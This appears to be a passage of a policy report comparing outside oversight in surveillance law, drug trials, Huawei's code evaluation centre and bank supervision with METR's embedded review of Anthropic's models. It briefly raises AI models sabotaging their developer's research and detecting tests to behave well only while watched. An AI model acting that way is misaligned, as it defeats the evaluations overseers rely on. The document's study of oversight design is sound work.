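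Anderson's best-known report, *A Question of Trust* (2015), shows that a reviewer without binding powers can influence legislation. After examining the secret use of surveillance powers, he recommended replacing the existing laws with a single clear one and having judges approve interception warrants, which ministers had previously issued alone. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 kept ministers in the process but required judges to approve most of their warrants. Two other inquiries in 2015 also called for a new law, so the change was not due to Anderson's report alone.

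Parliament had asked for his report and could act on his advice. The government needed Parliament's votes to keep some of its surveillance powers because the existing law was due to expire at the end of 2016. If a reviewer publishes an equally good report on an AI company, the company may be the only body that can carry out the recommendations.

### Why AI review is harder to arrange

All three arrangements rest on statutes, and the body under review is the state. If a judge rejects a surveillance request, the government cannot lawfully go ahead by dismissing the adviser or finding a friendlier court. Unless a law or binding agreement prevents it, an AI developer that dislikes its reviewer can usually withdraw access and release the model anyway, no matter who appointed the reviewer.

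The outsiders in these cases also deal mostly with what the law means or what somebody did. A lawyer can read a statute and a description of a search filter and show that the filter breaks the statute, but a reviewer has to run experiments to find out whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. Four of the ten people on the American court's list have technical jobs, but they help judges understand technology, which is easier than predicting how a new model will behave.

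Anderson came closer to technical review in 2016, when he examined whether the intelligence agencies needed their powers to collect data in bulk. His team included a technical expert and a barrister who had worked as a special advocate. They studied about 60 cases that the agencies had put forward and checked them against internal documents. The team could ask whether bulk data had helped and whether another method would have worked because the operations were over, whereas someone reviewing a model before its release has no past operations to check.

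## How do medicine, telecoms and banking review confidential evidence?

In medicine, telecoms and banking, outsiders judge confidential technical evidence while the activity under review is still going on. A data monitoring committee follows a clinical trial's results while they are still hidden from the company paying for the trial. In 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire began examining software from the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei to reassure the British government. American bank examiners have desks inside the largest banks, and Anthropic compares METR's position to theirs.

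### A committee that sees the results first

A typical drug trial randomly assigns patients to the new drug or to a placebo or older treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Someone still has to check during the trial that the drug isn't killing people. If the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, did the checking, early results might tempt it to recruit different patients or change what it measured. Doctors who heard that the drug was doing better might refuse to give anyone the placebo.

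The trial's sponsor appoints and pays a small committee, usually several specialists in the disease and a statistician, who have no other part in the trial. Before they see any results, they agree with the sponsor on a charter that sets out when they will meet, what they will see and what would lead them to recommend stopping. The sponsor's staff can attend the first part of each meeting, which deals with practical matters such as recruitment. Then they leave, and another statistician shows the committee the results for each group. Afterwards the committee normally tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial, without giving the numbers.

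The sponsor may reject this advice, but if it ignored a recommendation to stop the trial, it would have to explain why to the hospitals' ethics boards and to the regulator, whose approval it needs to sell the drug.

### How often can a committee look?

Suppose a drug has no effect. If the committee analyses the results once, at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which occurs when the two groups differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If the committee looks five times at equal intervals and stops the first time the difference passes 1.96 standard errors, that chance rises to about 14%. Five independent tests would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

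The O'Brien-Fleming rule, published in 1979, brings the total false-positive rate back to 5% by requiring much stronger evidence to stop early. With *K* planned looks, the threshold at look *k* is *c*√(*K*/*k*) standard errors, where *c* is about 2.04 for five looks.

| Look | Data collected | Threshold in standard errors | Chance of a false alarm at this look alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
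| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Suppose a trial with two equal groups expects 100 deaths, and its committee looks at the data after every 20. The difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, is roughly the gap between their death counts divided by the square root of all deaths so far. Under an ordinary 5% test, 15 deaths against 5 at the first look would be enough to stop. Under O'Brien-Fleming, the committee stops at any look where one group has at least 22 more deaths than the other, so even 20 deaths against none at the first look would fall just short.

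Committees treat the thresholds as guidelines, and none would let a trial continue after 20 deaths in one group just because a formula allowed it. Many set a lower threshold for harm than for benefit, so that patients don't keep dying until the harm is as certain as a benefit would need to be.

AI developers can make the same statistical mistake. For example, a developer might compare a new safeguard with the old one after each of five batches of tests and stop when the new one first looks better. This raises the chance of a false alarm, and a reader who sees only the final figures can't tell that the developer stopped this way. The developer could prevent the problem by giving a reviewer its testing plan before the first batch.

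### A trial stopped for harm

Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress such beats. In 1987 the US government-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the irregular beats, so by the usual measure the treatment was working.

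In April 1989, the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the trial's funder did so. In their final report in 1991, the investigators wrote that 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The difference in death rates is about four standard errors.

An individual doctor could hardly have noticed that the drugs were killing patients, because some of these patients were going to die anyway. Only a comparison with a placebo group could show the extra deaths. The trial also shows that substitute measures can mislead. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which seemed to mean a safer heart, much as a low rate of deception in tests seems to mean a safer AI model.

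### The chair's ties to Merck

In 1999 Merck was testing its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, on about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The VIGOR trial examined whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older painkiller, naproxen. Late that year the trial's monitoring committee saw about twice as many deaths and serious heart problems in the Vioxx group as in the naproxen group. The committee let the trial continue to its planned end in 2000 and asked Merck to prepare an analysis of the heart problems.

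NPR reported in 2006 that the chair's family held about $73,000 of Merck shares, and that the chair agreed to a paid consulting contract with Merck around the time the trial ended. Nobody has shown that either tie affected the decision to continue the trial, and there were reasons to continue. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could have arisen because naproxen protected the heart, as Merck argued. Vioxx also roughly halved serious stomach problems. But a committee without conflicts could have made the same decision without leaving patients to wonder whether financial ties had influenced it.

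The committee also had no control over what Merck published. The main paper was based on 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. It left out three more in the Vioxx group that happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a monitoring board for another of its trials recommended stopping that trial.

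### A model is not a drug

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so a committee can add up results over months. A model changes throughout training, and results from an early checkpoint may be a poor guide to a later one. Deaths in a trial are also easy to count, whereas the AI harms that matter most may happen once or not at all. Unlike a drug, a model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only until the test is over.

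It is also hard to keep AI test results from the developer the way drug trials keep results from the sponsor. Doctors at many hospitals treat the patients, so the sponsor can run a trial without seeing which patients are doing well. An AI developer runs the model on its own machines and usually sees the results before any reviewer. An outside committee could see results first only on tests it had written and kept private, and even then the developer might record the questions.

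### Huawei's code in Banbury

British phone companies bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, and the government worried that it might contain accidental or deliberate weaknesses. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to look for them. Huawei owns and funds the centre. Verdict reported that Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, said this was to protect Huawei's intellectual property.

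The state nevertheless controls much of the work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves the yearly list of products to examine, and GCHQ leads in appointing senior managers. The evaluation centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. They need the same security clearance as intelligence officers, which typically takes six months, and they work under escort until they get it.

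An oversight board has supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members include officials, other Huawei managers and representatives of phone companies. The board works by consensus, but GCHQ has the final say in a disagreement. Each year the board commissions an audit of whether the centre can work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The government pays the auditor, though the deputy chair from Huawei must approve the choice. GCHQ, not the auditor, assesses the technical work.

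Ernst & Young's audit for 2020 found that the safeguards worked but noted four lapses, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei had delivered six of nine pieces of requested hardware late, a problem auditors had also raised in earlier years. The letter that lets the centre's director manage its money and staff had expired on 20 December and was not immediately replaced. The board was satisfied that neither lapse had affected the work. It was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

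An AI developer could restrict a reviewer in the same ways without changing its reports, by supplying models late or writing a contract that excludes a potentially embarrassing product. A yearly audit of the reviewer's independence would at least record these restrictions.

### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In its 2016 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that any risks from Huawei to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could offer only "limited assurance" of this. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why in detail.

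The centre could not show that the source code it read matched the software running in British networks. Other programs turn source code into the binary that runs on the equipment, and Huawei's process for doing this was too disorderly for the centre to confirm the match. AI reviewers face the same problem when they need to know whether customers get the model that the reviewers tested.

The code was poor. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used security component. A later version had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei required programmers to use safe memory-handling functions, yet some code redefined a safe function as an unsafe one. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone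 companies.

The NCSC believed that bad engineering, rather than Chinese state interference, had caused the defects, which any attacker could exploit. It could still give limited assurance because the centre's work meant that the defects in existing equipment were fairly well understood. It expected new products to be harder to manage.

The board, which included Huawei executives, agreed unanimously on the 2019 report. The published version contained the full analysis, with no confidential annex. Huawei paid for the centre, but the findings were harsh. In Gujarat, by contrast, polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors, most of whom wrote lenient reports. The most likely reason for the difference is that Huawei couldn't replace the centre with a more lenient one.

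### Did the findings change anything?

Huawei fixed individual flaws much more readily than it changed how it worked. The British authorities first demanded better control of software versions in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of the faults that later led to limited assurance, but Huawei rejected the findings. In 2018 the board asked for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. The first plan was unacceptable, and four weeks later Huawei had made no substantive progress.

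Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion to improve its software engineering. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), Huawei said that the board's findings provided "vital input". The board replied, in effect, that Huawei had set a budget but had not produced a plan.

By the end of 2020, the centre could match source code to the deployed software for eight product builds, and Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year. Huawei had also fixed critical flaws in broadband equipment that the centre had found in 2019. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes a 2019 vulnerability, probably caused by Huawei's failure to follow its own coding rules, that was fixed before anyone could exploit it. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020.

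The government eventually banned phone companies from installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and required them to remove what is already there by the end of 2027, according to the government announcement *Huawei legal notices issued*. The immediate cause was American sanctions in May 2020, which changed how Huawei could make its products and made the NCSC doubt that it could still vouch for some of them. The centre's findings had not led to a ban in the previous two years.

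City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a report that a minister shelved the board's annual report, and says none has appeared since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government later said "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced the board's scrutiny. An outside reviewer's right to publish is weaker if a government can cancel the report.

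The centre is a good model for protecting secrets. Its building satisfied British security officials, and Huawei approved it to hold all of the company's source code. However, the centre aimed to examine each relevant product every two years, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. Reviewers can also find a fault by reading source code line by line, which nobody can yet do with a model's weights. And Huawei accepted the centre so that it could sell to British phone companies, a market the government could have shut it out of. AI developers have no comparable reason to accept a private reviewer.

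### Examiners inside the bank

Regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks all year. National bank examiners may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They can also read the bank's legal advice, because federal law lets a bank show privileged documents to its regulator without giving up the right to withhold them from others. Anthropic, by contrast, does not let METR see privileged material.

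If examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In 2018, after scandals at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its management. The limit lasted until 2025.

The law keeps most of a bank examination secret. Examination reports belong to the regulator, an examiner who leaks one can go to prison, and a bank may not tell the public even that it received a good rating. Formal enforcement orders are public. Secrecy encourages frankness and avoids panic, since a published bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money and ruin a bank that might have recovered.

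Banks pay much of the cost of their supervision through compulsory fees, but they don't pay their examiners directly. This protects examiners from pressure from any one bank, as long as banks can't easily change regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

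### When examiners defer to the bank

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised many of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Beim could interview anyone he liked, but the results were to remain secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

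After interviewing dozens of employees, Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, and layers of internal checking watered down their findings. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) quotes his finding that a number of people thought supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks". One supervisor described his experience as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Beim also found that internal gatekeepers used their authority to protect the banks. He recommended hiring expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

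Beim's evidence came from interviews, so it shows what employees believed rather than how many problems they let pass. It also suggests that working in a bank's offices was only part of the trouble. An examiner who stays on good terms with the bank does little damage if her managers back her objections, but these examiners expected that their managers would not.

Later events suggest the problem persisted. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings at the New York Fed before it dismissed her in 2012, after seven months. She said her bosses had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over this, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. At a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator said former employees had come forward with "troubling reports" about the bank examination teams.

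In 2009, experts from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination of a JPMorgan unit, but the New York Fed never carried it out. In 2012 the unit made trading losses that eventually reached $6 billion. National Review, a conservative magazine, blamed both regulatory capture and the regulator having too many jobs. The missed examination fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

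Examiners can also identify a problem and still do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

Bank regulators have several rules to keep examiners independent of the banks they examine. They rotate team leaders, and they bar senior examiners from taking a job with the bank for a year after leaving the agency. METR's reported terms at Anthropic include no such rules.

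### Anthropic's comparison

According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic justifies the comparison by arguing that a large bank, like an AI developer, knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

| | Data monitoring committee | Huawei centre | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The sponsor | Huawei employs them; GCHQ vets them and leads senior appointments | The regulator | Anthropic chose METR |
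| Who pays? | The sponsor | Huawei; the government pays for the audit of independence | The regulator, largely from compulsory fees | METR's donors, though developers provide free model access |
| What do they see? | Results for each group, before the sponsor does | Source code and equipment | All the bank's affairs, including privileged documents | About what Anthropic's risk staff see, with some exclusions |
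| What does the public see? | Usually nothing until the trial ends | The board's annual reports, up to 2021 | Formal enforcement orders, but not examinations | METR's assessments, after narrow redactions |
| Who can stop the activity? | The sponsor, or the drug regulator | The government | The regulator | Anthropic |

METR's position resembles an examiner's mainly in day-to-day matters, such as having a desk, a laptop and colleagues to question. It also has an internal barrier that would suit an examiner, since Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. But unlike a bank under examination, Anthropic decides which of its secrets matter to the review. It generally keeps its model architecture from the team because METR also works with other companies, but says it will try to share details, after internal approval,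 when they really matter.

METR's team of six is also very small. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a firm that sells security services, is quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasted the team with banks' teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and "decades of examined process", and expected it to spend most of its time just keeping up with the reading. A small team can still find serious faults if it picks its questions well. But METR has to decide what counts as an acceptable risk as it goes along, whereas bank examiners work from settled standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold.

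The payment arrangement in Anthropic's newer partnership, with Accenture, is less like banking's than METR's is. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of its work, according to Clubic, but Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such reviews. That funding would be closer to the compulsory fees that banks pay.

Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it found. Examiners can keep their findings confidential because their agencies can give banks orders. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is its main means of pressure. The fear of causing a bank run doesn't justify limiting what METR publishes, because a model does not become more dangerous when customers stop using it.
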